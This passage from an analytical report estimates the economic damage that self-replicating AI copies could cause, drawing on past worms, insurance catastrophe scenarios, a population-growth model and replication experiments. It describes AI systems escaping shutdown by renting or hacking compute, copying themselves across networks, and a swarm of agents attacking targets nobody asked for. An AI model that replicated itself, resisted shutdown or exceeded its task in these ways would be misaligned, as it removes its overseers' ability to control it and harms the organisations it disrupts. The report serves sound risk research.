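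W = P^((α − 2)/(α − 1))

where α is a number above 2, and values closer to 2 mean greater concentration. American household wealth has an α of about 2.32, so the top 1% own about a third of it. Complaints to a US internet crime centre showed a mean loss of $5,580 and a median of $575, a gap that in this kind of distribution puts 78% of the losses on the top 1%. In a survey of 1,000 such victims, ten people would supply most of the estimate, and nobody checks their answers.

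Exaggeration and typing errors don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero but there is no limit to how much somebody can overstate one. Surveys also overcount victims when victims are more likely to reply than other people. If half of victims reply and only a tenth of everyone else does, the ratio of victims to non-victims among the replies will be five times the real ratio. Florêncio and Herley concluded that such surveys should not be trusted at all. A colleague of theirs, who had already called security surveys too flawed to serve as evidence, argued for only a small exception in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys* (2011).

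Their examples are mostly about individuals, but losses from worms are concentrated too. Merck alone accounts for over a third of the eight companies' costs from NotPetya, and all eight were already very large companies. A random sample of 1,000 companies would almost certainly miss Merck, FedEx and Maersk, so an estimate based on it would be much too low. If the sample happened to include one of them, the estimate would be far too high.

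Weak numbers then become familiar through repetition. The administration's public statement on NotPetya, in February 2018, put the damage in the billions of dollars, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *White House*. The figure of over $10 billion appeared later that year, when Bossert confirmed an internal assessment to Wired's Andy Greenberg. The White House does not appear to have published the assessment, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers Ukraine, lost sales or customers' losses. Reference works now give the number as the estimated global loss, as Minárik does.

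Press reports of losses can also be wrong or out of date. Fortune (2018) wrote that Maersk had spent up to $300 million on replacing PCs and servers, but that figure was the total effect on its profits, including lost business. MLex's *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers* gives twice the customer loss reported in the final version of the study it covers, apparently because it describes an earlier draft. The final version, *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023), still reports that the effect on customers multiplied the initial loss by four.

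For NotPetya, $1.8 billion is a solid minimum, $9 billion is a defensible estimate of the losses to eight companies and their customers, and $10 billion is plausible but impossible to check. The estimates for the older worms are much less reliable, and Slammer's could be several times too high or too low.

### How AI copies would differ from worms

Even perfect records of past worms would help estimate the damage from replicators only if replicators behaved similarly. There are reasons to expect replicators to do either more or less damage than the worms did.

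WannaCry used a single security hole, whereas Guan and colleagues' prototype looked for whatever weakness each machine had. In Global News, Zhengxiong Li, the Colorado computer scientist, likewise worries about a worm that could improvise. Such a worm could reach more machines. Suppose that each of ten holes is open on 10% of machines, independently of the others. A worm that can use one hole reaches 10% of machines, and one that can use all ten reaches 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

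The real gain would be smaller, since vulnerabilities tend to cluster on neglected machines. But even a second way in matters a great deal. NotPetya used stolen passwords to infect patched computers that would otherwise have been safe.

Defenders also had time to patch against older worms, though many didn't use it. Microsoft had released a patch about a month before Code Red, two months before WannaCry and six months before Slammer. Crosignani and colleagues note that many firms delay updates for fear of breaking their other software. Patching within a month would have protected a company from Slammer and from WannaCry's main route of attack. But Guan and colleagues report that their prototype can exploit a newly published vulnerability within hours. If replicators can do this in practice, a company that patches within a month would be exposed for most of that month.

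A worm also can't adapt when something stops it. A researcher, Marcus Hutchins, halted most of WannaCry's spread within hours by registering a web address that the worm checked before it attacked. AI copies might have found a way around this or tried a different attack. The table lists losses from single outbreaks. A replicator that caused three outbreaks the size of WannaCry in one year would cost $12 billion, more than any worm in the table.

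The old worms faced much weaker defenses. Hardly anyone ran a firewall in 1988. Windows computers did not have one switched on by default until 2004, after four of the six outbreaks, and automatic updates became normal at about the same time. The billions in losses that Computer Economics attributed to ILOVEYOU and Code Red date from a time when an attachment or a single web request could take over much of what was online.

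Defenders have AI too, and Bailey's remark about changing economics also applies to them. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security work at Meta, discusses why AI has so far favoured defenders, who use it to fix bugs in bulk and monitor networks more closely than people can. He also discusses why the "cyber Pearl Harbor" predicted since the early 2000s never arrived. The failure of past predictions is some evidence against new ones, but it is weaker than it seems because the earlier forecasts concerned attacks that people would have to plan and carry out.

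AI copies would also spread slowly. Slammer's population doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, so it had done most of its damage before anyone could react. The Toronto prototype needed about five days to reach half of a small network, and The Korea Times reports that Anthropic expects an AI worm on weak hardware to grow more slowly than some conventional malware. Five days is long enough for a competent company to disconnect its main systems, though it may not be for one that doesn't notice the infection.

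The analogy is weakest on the motive for destruction. NotPetya was expensive because its makers wanted to cripple Ukraine and didn't care what else they damaged. A replicator runs on the machines it takes over, so erasing them would destroy its own computing power. If copies spread as widely as NotPetya but only used chips and electricity, the damage might be closer to Mirai's. A replicator that raised money through ransomware could do more damage, because it could lock the machines it couldn't use as hosts and keep the rest. The comparison with the worst worms is therefore too pessimistic unless the copies extort or sabotage.

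### From past worms to a dollar range

At today's prices, NotPetya's $10 billion in damage is roughly $13 billion, and ILOVEYOU's $8.75 billion is about $17 billion. If AI copies using ransomware hit three times as many large companies as NotPetya did, at the same cost per company, the loss would be around $40 billion. If better patching and monitoring cut their reach to a tenth of NotPetya's, it would be $1.3 billion. Where the loss would fall between these two hypothetical cases depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

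An outbreak would have to be more than ten times as costly as NotPetya to cause losses in the hundreds of billions. Spreading more effectively is very unlikely to be enough, because NotPetya already hit Merck, Maersk and FedEx, which were among the largest companies in their industries, and the number of similar companies is limited. Losses on that scale would probably require the failure of something that thousands of large companies all rely on. None of the six worms caused a long failure of that kind, so their losses can't be used to estimate what one would cost.

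## The case that losses could reach hundreds of billions or trillions

Anthropic's chief executive has warned of losses far larger than any computer worm has caused. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the whole internet and hold it with a lasting botnet, "potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". He expects greater damage if AI becomes more powerful without guardrails. Some press reports, including one in Gulf News, give the figure only as "billions", which is a much weaker claim.

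Amodei argues that AI has improved drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 because it now helps to build the next generation of AI. He also points to the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He accepts that the incident did minimal economic damage, but he thinks that an equally misaligned swarm with greater abilities could have been catastrophic. His argument is a reason to expect the next incident to be worse, but it doesn't support any particular estimate of the losses.

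He gives the figure in parentheses and doesn't explain how many machines the botnet would hold, what it would do with them, how long it would last or who would lose the money. He gives no probability and writes only that a swarm "could be capable" of this. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, adds that OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous behaviour) turned off. Greg Notch, the technology chief of the security company Expel, told her that a malicious swarm was "far-fetched" and that people can invent endless plots if they don't have to show their working.

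The sum is plausible if the premise is true. The world economy produces roughly $120 trillion a year, or about $330 billion a day. If a botnet disrupted the internet badly enough to stop a tenth of that output for a week, the loss would be about $230 billion. The dispute is about whether "taking over" the internet would involve disruption on this scale. A botnet that ran on a billion devices without disrupting them might cause very little damage. Numa Dhamani, who heads machine learning at the security company iVerify, told Sabin that it is more useful to ask what taking over means operationally, since the internet runs across many different networks and technologies.

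### Why the damage might not stop

In most cyberattacks, somebody eventually removes the malware and the losses end. Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, describes how AI copies could avoid being removed. In his account, reported by Gulf News, an AI system bending the rules to reach its goal contacts a company that sells computing power and starts running on that company's hardware, where its developer can't turn it off. The company has no reason to turn it off while somebody pays the bills. The system then hacks more hardware or acquires money, such as Bitcoin, and spreads again.

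John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, thinks this is unrealistic for current models. But he agrees that if it happened, people would shut the model down in one place and it would reappear in another, perhaps in Russia, where they couldn't reach it.

Copies that persist could cause very large total losses without any single disaster. If they caused a $5 billion outage every month for three years, the losses would come to $180 billion. This estimate implausibly assumes that victims learn nothing from the first few outages, but it also assumes that the copies don't improve.

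Aguirre gives a stronger explanation of why the copies would survive than of why they would do so much harm. He acknowledges that an AI system might have no clear motive to hack a hospital. He finds attacks on critical infrastructure easier to imagine when an adversary uses AI for ransom or geopolitical ends, but in that case the adversary would control the AI.

### Many victims at once

Losses are most likely to reach hundreds of billions if many organisations stop working at once because they depend on the same software, supplier or network. Rahul Madduluri, a co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global impact. She also reports that researchers at Calif used AI to help build a worm that could hijack people's accounts on the Chinese messaging app WeChat and spread to their contacts without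 anyone clicking on anything.

Four published models, none of them about AI replicators, show what it takes to reach such losses. *A Worst-Case Worm* (2004), by the computer security researchers Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson, models a destructive Windows worm. The other three came from the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, which designs disaster scenarios so that insurers can test whether they could pay the claims. CyRiM's *Bashe attack* (2019) covers a global ransomware attack. *Business Blackout* (2015), published by the London insurance market Lloyd's, covers an attack on the American power grid, and Lloyd's (2023) covers one on a major payments system.

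| Model | Period of disruption or loss | Stated likelihood | Total | What the total measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver and Paxson: Windows worm | One outbreak | A plausible worst case | $52 billion to $103 billion | Direct damage in the United States |
| CyRiM: ransomware | Interruption of up to 30 days | "Unlikely" and "extreme, yet plausible" | $85 billion to $193 billion | Lost revenue, clean-up and ransoms worldwide; $10 billion to $27 billion insured |
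| Lloyd's: power grid | Blackout lasting up to weeks | Within a 1-in-200-year risk | $243 billion to over $1 trillion | Impact on the US economy; up to $71.1 billion insured |
| Lloyd's: payments | Five years | 1 in 30 years to 1 in 1,000 years | $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion | Lost world GDP |

The totals can't be compared directly, because the $16 trillion is lost output over five years and the $103 billion is for damaged computers. The events also differ in size.

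### The worst-case worm, term by term

Weaver and Paxson imagined a worm that breaks in through a service running on most Windows computers and then destroys what it can. Their calculation is close to the one behind the estimates for real worms, with two additions for permanent damage:

loss = machines × (repair + idle time + chance of losing data × value of the data + chance of hardware damage × cost of the hardware)

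The data term matters for machines without a usable backup. The hardware term covers computers that need a new part because the worm has corrupted their built-in start-up software.

This example uses invented figures to show how the terms combine. Suppose each machine needs $400 of repair and its user loses $320 of work. If one machine in five also loses data worth $1,000, that adds an average of $200 per machine, and if one in ten needs an $800 part, that adds another $80. The total is $1,000 per machine, so a worm that reached 50 million machines would cost $50 billion. That is near the bottom of Weaver and Paxson's original range, which is roughly $90 billion to $180 billion after adjusting for inflation.

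Damage to the computers themselves is unlikely to reach trillions of dollars. At $1,000 per computer, a trillion dollars in damage would require a billion wrecked computers. Larger totals have to come from what other people lose when the computers stop working, and Weaver and Paxson did not count those losses.

The network engineer Donelan (2004), in *Worst cast worm damage estimates*, objected that some people rebuild their Windows computers several times a year anyway, and asked how much extra a worm would cost if companies already budget for this. This is a fair criticism of the repair term, but it doesn't apply to the value of lost data, and rebuilding all the computers at once is much harder than rebuilding one. Fifty million machines at eight hours each would need 400 million hours of work. A million technicians working ten hours a day would take 40 days, and the users at the back of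 the queue would be idle for most of that time, which a formula with a fixed cost per machine doesn't capture.

### A global ransomware attack

In the Bashe scenario, criminals email companies an attachment that appears to be about a year-end bonus. When an employee opens it, the malware encrypts computers on the company's network and forwards the email to everyone in the victims' address books. Within 24 hours it has encrypted nearly 30 million devices. The criminals ask for $700 per device, while cleaning one costs $350.

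The assumed reach is modest for so large a total. In the mildest variant, the malware works on an operating system that runs 43.1% of the world's devices, but it gets into only 1% to 9% of companies, depending on their size and industry, or about 250,000 in all. In most of those companies, it reaches fewer than 40% of the devices.

Most of the $85 billion comes from interrupted business. CyRiM multiplied each infected company's affected daily revenue by the number of days its systems were down. Together with a smaller loss from reduced consumer spending, this came to $50 billion. Losses passed along supply chains added $26 billion, clean-up $8 billion and ransoms only about $1 billion. The amount criminals collect is therefore a poor guide to the harm they cause, and the same could be true of a replicator that raised money through ransoms.

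These revenue figures overstate the economic damage, as Merck's lost sales did. But the modellers left out public institutions and companies with fewer than 20 employees, which lowers the figures.

The Bashe scenario's estimate of indirect losses, which is less than half of direct losses, looks low compared with the evidence from NotPetya. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's study of NotPetya found that the victims' customers lost four times as much as the victims themselves. Applying that ratio to Bashe's $59 billion of direct losses would give a total of about $295 billion. This is probably too high, since NotPetya's best-documented victims were unusually important suppliers, but the total depends heavily on this ratio, which researchers have measured for only one attack.

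In the most severe variant, the malware also works on a second operating system and deletes victims' backups. It infects 613,000 companies and costs $193 billion, or about $315,000 per company. The mildest variant costs about $340,000 per company. Deleting backups therefore seems to add almost nothing to the average loss, apparently because the modelled pattern of outages is the same in both variants. If companies without backups took months to recover, losses in the most severe variant would exceed $193 billion.

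CyRiM places this variant at the 95th percentile among versions of the same attack. This doesn't mean the attack has a 5% chance of happening.

### Blackouts and payment failures

In the grid scenario, attackers damage 50 generators and 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, D.C. lose power, according to SecurityWeek's *Cyber Insurance*. Greentech Media's *Cyber Attack on U.S. Power Plants Could Cause $1T in Economic Damage* reports that some of the power returns within 24 hours but the rest takes weeks. Ports close, electric water pumps fail and transport breaks down. Lincoln Daily News' *Cyber attack on U.S. power grid could cost economy $1 trillion* reports that the Cambridge researchers considered the scenario improbable but technically possible, and within the 1-in-200-year risk for which insurers should prepare.

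As a rough check, the lower total of $243 billion is about $2,600 for each person without power. American output per head was then around $155 a day, so the loss equals about 17 days of everyone in the region producing nothing. At $1 trillion it would be about 69 days. The lower figure is believable for a blackout that lasts weeks in some places and damages equipment. The higher one would require either a much longer blackout or economic harm that lasts after power returns. Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Lloyd's Business Blackout* (2015) gives an insured loss of $71.1 billion for the most extreme variant, only about 7% of the total, so using insured losses as the cost of a catastrophe would greatly understate it.

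The payments scenario has the largest total because it covers the whole world and counts lost output for five years. Lloyd's *Counting the economic cost* includes the targets' lost work and repair costs, then adds disruption to industries and supply chains that rely on the payments network, lower productivity and weaker consumer confidence. The $3.5 trillion total is about 0.6% of what the world produces in five years, so a shock can cause trillions in losses by making almost everyone slightly poorer for a long time.

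That $3.5 trillion is an average of three variants, weighted by how likely each is. The mildest costs $2.2 trillion and carries about 84% of the weight, so if such an attack happened, the most likely loss would be well below the average. The most extreme costs $16 trillion, and the published average implies a little over $9 trillion for the middle one.

Multiplying each loss by its probability gives an expected loss of $140 billion, but it is unclear what period this covers. Lloyd's says the probabilities apply to the next five years and gives the mildest variant a 3.32% chance. It also calls that variant a 1-in-30-year event, which would have about a 3.3% chance of happening in one year and about a 16% chance in five. The expected loss is $140 billion a year if the probabilities are annual, or $28 billion a year if they cover five years.

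### The CrowdStrike outage

These models are hypothetical, but on 19 July 2024 a single fault did disable many computers at once. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, sent customers a faulty update to a program that detects intruders on Windows computers. The program runs so deep inside Windows that the fault crashed the whole computer, and many computers crashed again each time they restarted. The failure grounded flights and disrupted banks, hospitals, news outlets and government offices. Gulf News treats it as a sign of how much the world depends on a few providers.

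Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the Fortune 500 (the largest American companies by revenue), excluding Microsoft, suffered $5.4 billion in direct losses. It expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of this. The worldwide loss must have been higher, because the estimate excludes smaller firms, public services and every company based outside the United States.

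Quick repair kept the total down. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, and technicians could fix a computer by deleting one file, though they often had to do this by hand at each machine. Nobody needed to recover stolen or encrypted data. Six days later, CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of Windows installations of the affected program were running again.

A slower recovery was expensive for Delta Air Lines. Other US airlines were mostly back to normal within a day or two, but Delta struggled for about five days to match crews with aircraft and cancelled some 7,000 flights. It estimated its losses at $500 million, nearly a tenth of Parametrix's estimate for the whole Fortune 500.

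A failure a hundred times as costly would mean losses of about $540 billion. This could happen if ten times as many machines failed for ten times as long. That would be 85 million devices, still under a tenth of all Windows machines, with recovery taking around two months instead of about a week. A fault in Windows itself, or in several widely used programs at once, could conceivably affect that many machines. Keeping them out of service for that long would be harder, because the malware would have to destroy data and backups, keep coming back after technicians removed it, or disable the tools they needed for repairs.

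The loss per day could rise or fall as an outage went on, however. A shop that closes for a day makes many of its sales the day after, while one that closes for two months may go bankrupt, so a long outage can cost more per day than a short one. But companies also learn to work around a failure, as Maersk did with manual processing after NotPetya, and this reduces the daily loss. The hardest failures to work around are those of services that thousands of companies need and can't replace, such as electricity or payments.

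### Would the attacks succeed?

Critics can reasonably object that the modellers assume attackers succeed at the hardest steps. The grid scenario begins with attackers who can damage 50 generators, and the payments scenario with attackers who can disable one of the best-defended systems in finance. Both also assume that recovery takes weeks or longer, although the organisations involved would have strong reasons to hurry. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* notes that the British government has also studied attacks on the financial system and found a catastrophic one unlikely. CyRiM acknowledged in 2019 that no coordinated cyberattack had yet caused catastrophic losses.

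The modellers assumed a successful attack because they wanted to estimate what an insurer would owe if one happened. They never claimed that these events were likely, which answers the charge of exaggeration, but their starting assumption also means that the totals aren't evidence that an attack would succeed.

The CrowdStrike outage is better evidence on that point. Systems at airlines, banks and hospitals with serious security budgets failed at the same time because these organisations had given a trusted supplier deep access to their computers. An attacker who controlled the same supplier would not have to defeat each company's defences separately. NotPetya's makers got into Ukrainian businesses this way, through an accounting program. The assumption of slow recovery is also more reasonable for an attack than for an accident, because an attacker would try to hide the cause and obstruct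 repairs, whereas CrowdStrike told its customers what had gone wrong and how to fix it.

A replicator trying to survive would have good reason to leave the most valuable shared systems alone. Its copies need electricity and network connections, and copies that rent their computing power also need working payment systems. A blackout of the eastern United States, for example, would shut down many of the servers they run on.

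A replicator might still break a widely used system by mistake, even if it gained nothing from doing so. CrowdStrike crashed its customers' computers by accident, and the people who attacked Dyn in 2016 were trying to take down a gaming network. A replicator that tried to slip its own code into a widely used program to gain access to more machines could crash them instead if the code had a bug. How long the outage lasted would depend on whether the supplier could still send out a clean update and whether customers would trust it.

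## Whether copies would multiply faster than they are removed

The loss from theft, extortion and most other harms depends on how many copies there are, although a single copy could cause a huge loss by breaking a widely used program. The three views first disagree about how the number of copies would change. Sceptics expect people to remove copies about as fast as new ones appear. People who fear losses as large as those from the worst computer worms, or far larger, expect copies to multiply faster than they are removed, at least for a while.

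Crawley and Tanaka's October 2026 model expresses this disagreement as a condition with measurable terms. They call it a toy theory, not a forecast. It is useful because it separates how well the copies spread from how well people remove them, and experiments have so far measured only the first.

### Copies that work alone

In the simpler version of the model, every copy tries by itself to set up others. Four quantities matter:

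- τ (tau), the average time an attempt takes;
- q, the probability that an attempt succeeds;
- κ (kappa), the average number of copies that a successful attempt adds;
- μ (mu), the removal rate, meaning the share of existing copies that disappear during one interval of length τ.

In each interval, N copies add κqN new ones on average and lose μN, so

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

The left side is the change in the population over one interval. The population grows if q is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if q is smaller.

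Suppose that an attempt takes a day, that each success adds one copy (κ = 1) and that a fifth of the copies disappear each day (μ = 0.2). The population then grows only if more than 20% of attempts succeed. If 10% succeed, it halves about every seven days, and 1,000 copies shrink to about one in ten weeks. If 30% succeed, it doubles about every seven days, and 1,000 copies grow to more than a million in the same period.

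Growth depends on the difference between the copying rate and the removal rate, so small errors in either matter a lot when the two are close. At a success rate of 21%, the population in this example would take 69 days to double. At 30%, it would stop growing if defenders raised the daily removal rate from 20% to 30%. An estimate of the success rate, q, therefore can't show on its own whether a population would grow.

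The number of copies per success, κ, matters just as much. Breaking into one server might add one copy, while a stolen cloud account with a high spending limit might support fifty. With κ = 50 and the same removal rate, the threshold falls to 0.4%, so a population could grow even if nearly all its attempts failed.

In this version, the size of the population doesn't affect whether it grows, because a population twice as large gains and loses twice as many copies. But the equation describes averages, and a small population can die out by bad luck. If copies are added and lost at random, at average rates of 0.3 and 0.2 per copy per day, a standard result implies that an outbreak starting from one copy has a two in three chance of dying out, compared with less than 2% for one starting from ten. Several escapes could therefore die out before one led to lasting growth, so a few early failures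 would be weak evidence that replicators can't spread.

### Copies that work together

Crawley and Tanaka are mainly concerned with copies that collaborate. In the second version of the model, all N copies work on one shared attempt in each interval, and its chance of success, p(N), rises with their number:

τ dN/dt = N(κp(N) − μ)

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success rate measured at a population of N_ref copies. The collaboration gain, β (beta), measures how much extra copies help. Each doubling of the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β). Crawley and Tanaka derive the second formula by treating an attempt as a search through a tree of possible actions. More copies can explore more branches, but each further level of the tree multiplies the number of branches, so the benefit of extra copies diminishes.

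In their example, 16 copies succeed 10% of the time, the threshold μ/κ is 20% and β is 0.035. Each doubling cuts the chance of failure by only about 2.4%, from 90% for 16 copies to about 88% for 32. After almost five doublings, at about 463 copies, the chance of failure has fallen to 80% and the success rate reaches the threshold. A group of 16 would therefore die out, but a group larger than about 463 would grow, even though no single copy had become more capable. Ecologists call this pattern the strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in a group than alone.

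If the model is roughly right, a company that tests 16 agents and finds that they can't sustain a population has learned little about whether 1,000 could. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI's published results for teams of agents on hacking-related tasks stop at 16, but the company used about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. The tasks differed, but the comparison shows how much larger deployments are than tests.

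A population just above the critical size would grow slowly at first. If κ is 1, μ is 0.2 and an attempt takes a day, 1,000 copies would be growing at a rate that doubles the population in about 33 days. At 10,000 copies, the doubling time would be eight or nine days. Defenders would therefore have weeks to notice a population that had just passed the critical size.

The figure of 463 is also very sensitive to the inputs. The critical population would be about 80 if the threshold μ/κ were 15% instead of 20%, and about 21,000 if it were 30%. Varying β has a similar effect. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to OpenAI's results for teams of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of hacking skill, and got values between 0.025 and 0.069. With the rest of the example unchanged, the critical population would be about 1,800 at the lowest value and 90 at the highest. They warn against extrapolating from these fits,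 each of which rests on three data points from a test that didn't involve setting up new agents.

Collaboration can also be inefficient. If the copies duplicate some of one another's work, the critical population rises to about 1,700 in one variant of the model. In another, copies in large groups hinder one another, and the population grows only when it is between about 760 and 2,600, so it would level off at the upper figure. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that copies could avoid that limit by splitting into independent groups.

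Much depends on the assumption that a joint success adds κ copies for every existing copy. When 500 copies succeed together, there must be room for hundreds more. The assumption fits a security hole that opens thousands of machines at once, but not a single hacked server. Suppose instead that each joint success added ten copies, however many took part. A population that lost a fifth of its members per interval could then never settle above 50, because at that size it would lose ten copies per interval.

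Both versions of the model assume that computing power never runs out and that defenders are no more likely to catch a copy in a large population than in a small one. Without a limit on computing power, a growing population in the model grows forever, so the model can indicate whether an outbreak would begin to grow but not how large it would become. Crawley and Tanaka suggest letting κ and μ vary with population size, which would fix both problems, but no one knows how they vary.

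### From a hundred copies to a million

Growing from 100 copies to a million takes about 13.3 doublings. How long that lasts depends entirely on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Time from 100 copies to a million |
|---|---|
| 75 minutes (Mirai's early rate) | 17 hours |
| 1 day | 13 days |
| 3 days | 40 days |
| 7 days | 3 months |
| 30 days | 13 months |

At the initial speed of the Slammer worm, growing from 100 copies to a million would take under two minutes. With a three-day doubling time, it would take about 40 days. People would have more time to respond, but the slow start could mislead them. There would be only about 10,000 copies on day 20, 1% of the final number, and half of the million would appear in the last three days. If defenders halted the growth on day 33 instead of day 40, the population would peak at about 200,000, four fifths lower.

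The table assumes a constant doubling time. It would probably lengthen as easy targets ran out and defenders reacted, or shorten if the copies got better at spreading.

### Early tests of replication

Most replication experiments measure something like q, the success rate. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China told two open-weight models, from Meta and Alibaba, to copy themselves. According to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*, Meta's model produced a working copy in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine of ten. The models used hardware the researchers had prepared and didn't have to break into anything, so these rates measure only the last part of the process.

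In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench through the UK's AI Security Institute. It tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 families, which covered obtaining resources, smuggling out model weights, setting up on new computers and staying there for a long time. RepliBench concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of replicating itself, though they succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well on 15 of the 20 families when it had ten attempts at each task.

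RepliBench scored the skills separately, which makes q hard to estimate from its results. If replication takes five consecutive steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds 33% of the time. At 50% per step, that falls to 3%. A model can therefore seem competent at each step and still almost never finish the sequence. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that the small 2026 models Anthropic tested could do many of the steps but struggled with the complete sequence.

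### Palisade's chain of copies

Palisade Research's May 2026 experiment did test the complete sequence. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 1,000 runs. Each target had no defences and one planted flaw that was easy to exploit.

The 81% success rate came from Claude Opus 4.6 installing an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B. Claude could not copy its own weights because they stay on Anthropic's servers. The results for open-weight models trying to copy themselves are a better guide to q. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs. Qwen3.6-27B, a newer and much smaller model, succeeded in 33% while running on a single data-centre chip. Between two successive 35-billion-parameter models, the success rate rose from 0% to 13%.

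These rates exclude runs in which the model refused to take part. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, and counting those as failures would lower its success rate from 19% to 7%. The 7% rate is right for an unmodified copy of the model that someone releases with instructions to break in and replicate. A criminal could probably retrain the model not to refuse, and its success rate would then be closer to 19%.

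Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single instruction, and it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without further help. They stopped the experiment there, though the last copy was ready to continue. The average of a little under an hour per copy is the best evidence on τ for good hardware, but it comes from one successful run.

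If an attempt takes an hour, a third of attempts succeed and nobody removes any copies, the population doubles about every two hours. A real outbreak would not sustain that rate. Each copy in the experiment was given an easy target with suitable chips, so the hour doesn't include time spent looking for one. The copies also didn't always do as well as the original. In separate tests with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 9% at the second link of the chain and 6% at the third, although the targets there had different flaws and may have been harder.

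Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared such test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He thought the research valuable and probably the first of its kind, but expected much less alarming results on a company network with even a medium level of monitoring. Better defences would change both the copying and removal rates in the model, because they would make attempts fail more often and remove more of the copies that got through.

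### The Toronto worm

Guan and colleagues tested their prototype worm at the University of Toronto on a more varied network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows servers, workstations and small internet-connected devices. In each of 15 runs, they released the worm from one machine and let it run for seven days without human help. On average, it replicated onto 20.4 machines, or about 62% of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

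Across all the runs, the agents made 954 attempts. They correctly identified the weakness in 785, gained full control of the machine in 346 and launched a working replica in 306. That puts q at about 32%, close to the rate for Palisade's small model. The rate varied a lot between targets, because the agents succeeded on easy machines after a few attempts but failed many times on difficult ones.

q would be lower on a real network, because every machine in the experiment had at least one planted weakness and none ran software to detect or block intruders. Guan and colleagues say they didn't test whether the worm could find a few weak machines among many well-protected ones. But they used a model from 2025 that fits on one chip, and most of its failures came from mistakes in the code it wrote. Newer models make fewer such mistakes.

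In Crawley and Tanaka's equation, more copies make more attempts, so growth should accelerate. The Toronto worm instead spread at a roughly constant rate, averaging about three machines a day, and slowed towards the end. At that rate, a population would need more than 900 years to reach a million machines. The growth was probably steady because a network of only 33 machines runs out of easy targets almost immediately. Even so, a doubling time for the internet can't be estimated from these results.

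Counting the copies is also difficult because only five of the 33 machines represented computers with chips that could run the model. Agents on the other machines sent their prompts to a model running elsewhere, and in the main experiment all the agents used the researchers' shared pool of chips. When Guan and colleagues separately tested whether the worm could install the model on real chips, it succeeded in 69% of 32 attempts. A replicator that had spread to 20 machines like these might have five copies that could run on their own. The other 15 machines would extend its reach but depend on those five or on chips in another network.

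The agents collaborated by sharing stolen passwords, avoiding attacking the same machine at once and retrying targets that another agent had failed to compromise. But Guan and colleagues didn't run the same worm without this cooperation, so their results don't provide a value for β.

### Anthropic's tests on cheap devices

Anthropic's October 2026 warning rests on several experiments described in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). None of them combined all the parts of a working replicator. In one, a 9-billion-parameter model got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware, which bears on how often a copy could set itself up on an unfamiliar machine. In another, 15 TV boxes shared a 26-billion-parameter model.

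The boxes' slow speed affects τ. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic estimates that at that speed the 9-billion-parameter model would need 28 to 51 hours to set itself up on a new host, and the larger model would need 71 to 150 hours. Zhou and Freeman therefore expect a doubling time of days.

The total amount of work is a poor guide to how long exponential growth takes, because the copies work in parallel. Tom's Hardware correctly calculates that infecting two million devices at 28 hours each would take one agent about 6,300 years, and presents this as a sign of how impractical the idea is. But if every copy set up another one every 28 hours, the population would pass two million after 21 doublings, or about 25 days. A real replicator would take far longer, because many attempts would fail and one copy might occupy several devices.

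In the third experiment, the simplified replication test, Zhou and Freeman put an agent on one of eight simulated Android devices that had no password protection. GLM-5.2, a very large open-weight model, completed the sequence on all eight in four out of five trials and on seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout, and it installed on each device a much smaller model that could not have continued alone. By the strict definition, there was arguably still only one copy. Anthropic itself describes the result as an upper bound on real-world success because the break-in was trivial, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026).

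q may rise over generations, although Crawley and Tanaka assume it stays fixed. Scripps News reports a test in which copies inherited notes from earlier attempts, and their success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as high as 84% in later ones. If the threshold were 60%, such a population would shrink at first and then grow. A replicator that survived its first weeks might therefore become harder to stop even if nobody released a better model.

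The prediction that small models could replicate by the end of 2026 applies only to the same simplified test, in which the devices had no passwords. Anthropic used past improvement in an index that combines many AI benchmarks to project when models of about 30 billion parameters would reach GLM-5.2's score. This assumes that skill at replication keeps pace with general ability.

Palisade's results show that the gap between capable models and available hardware is mainly a problem for replicators on cheap devices. A 27-billion-parameter model copied itself in a third of its runs when each target had a data-centre chip. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding that small models failed, because the two tests were different. But small replicators on good servers don't need the improvement that Anthropic projected.

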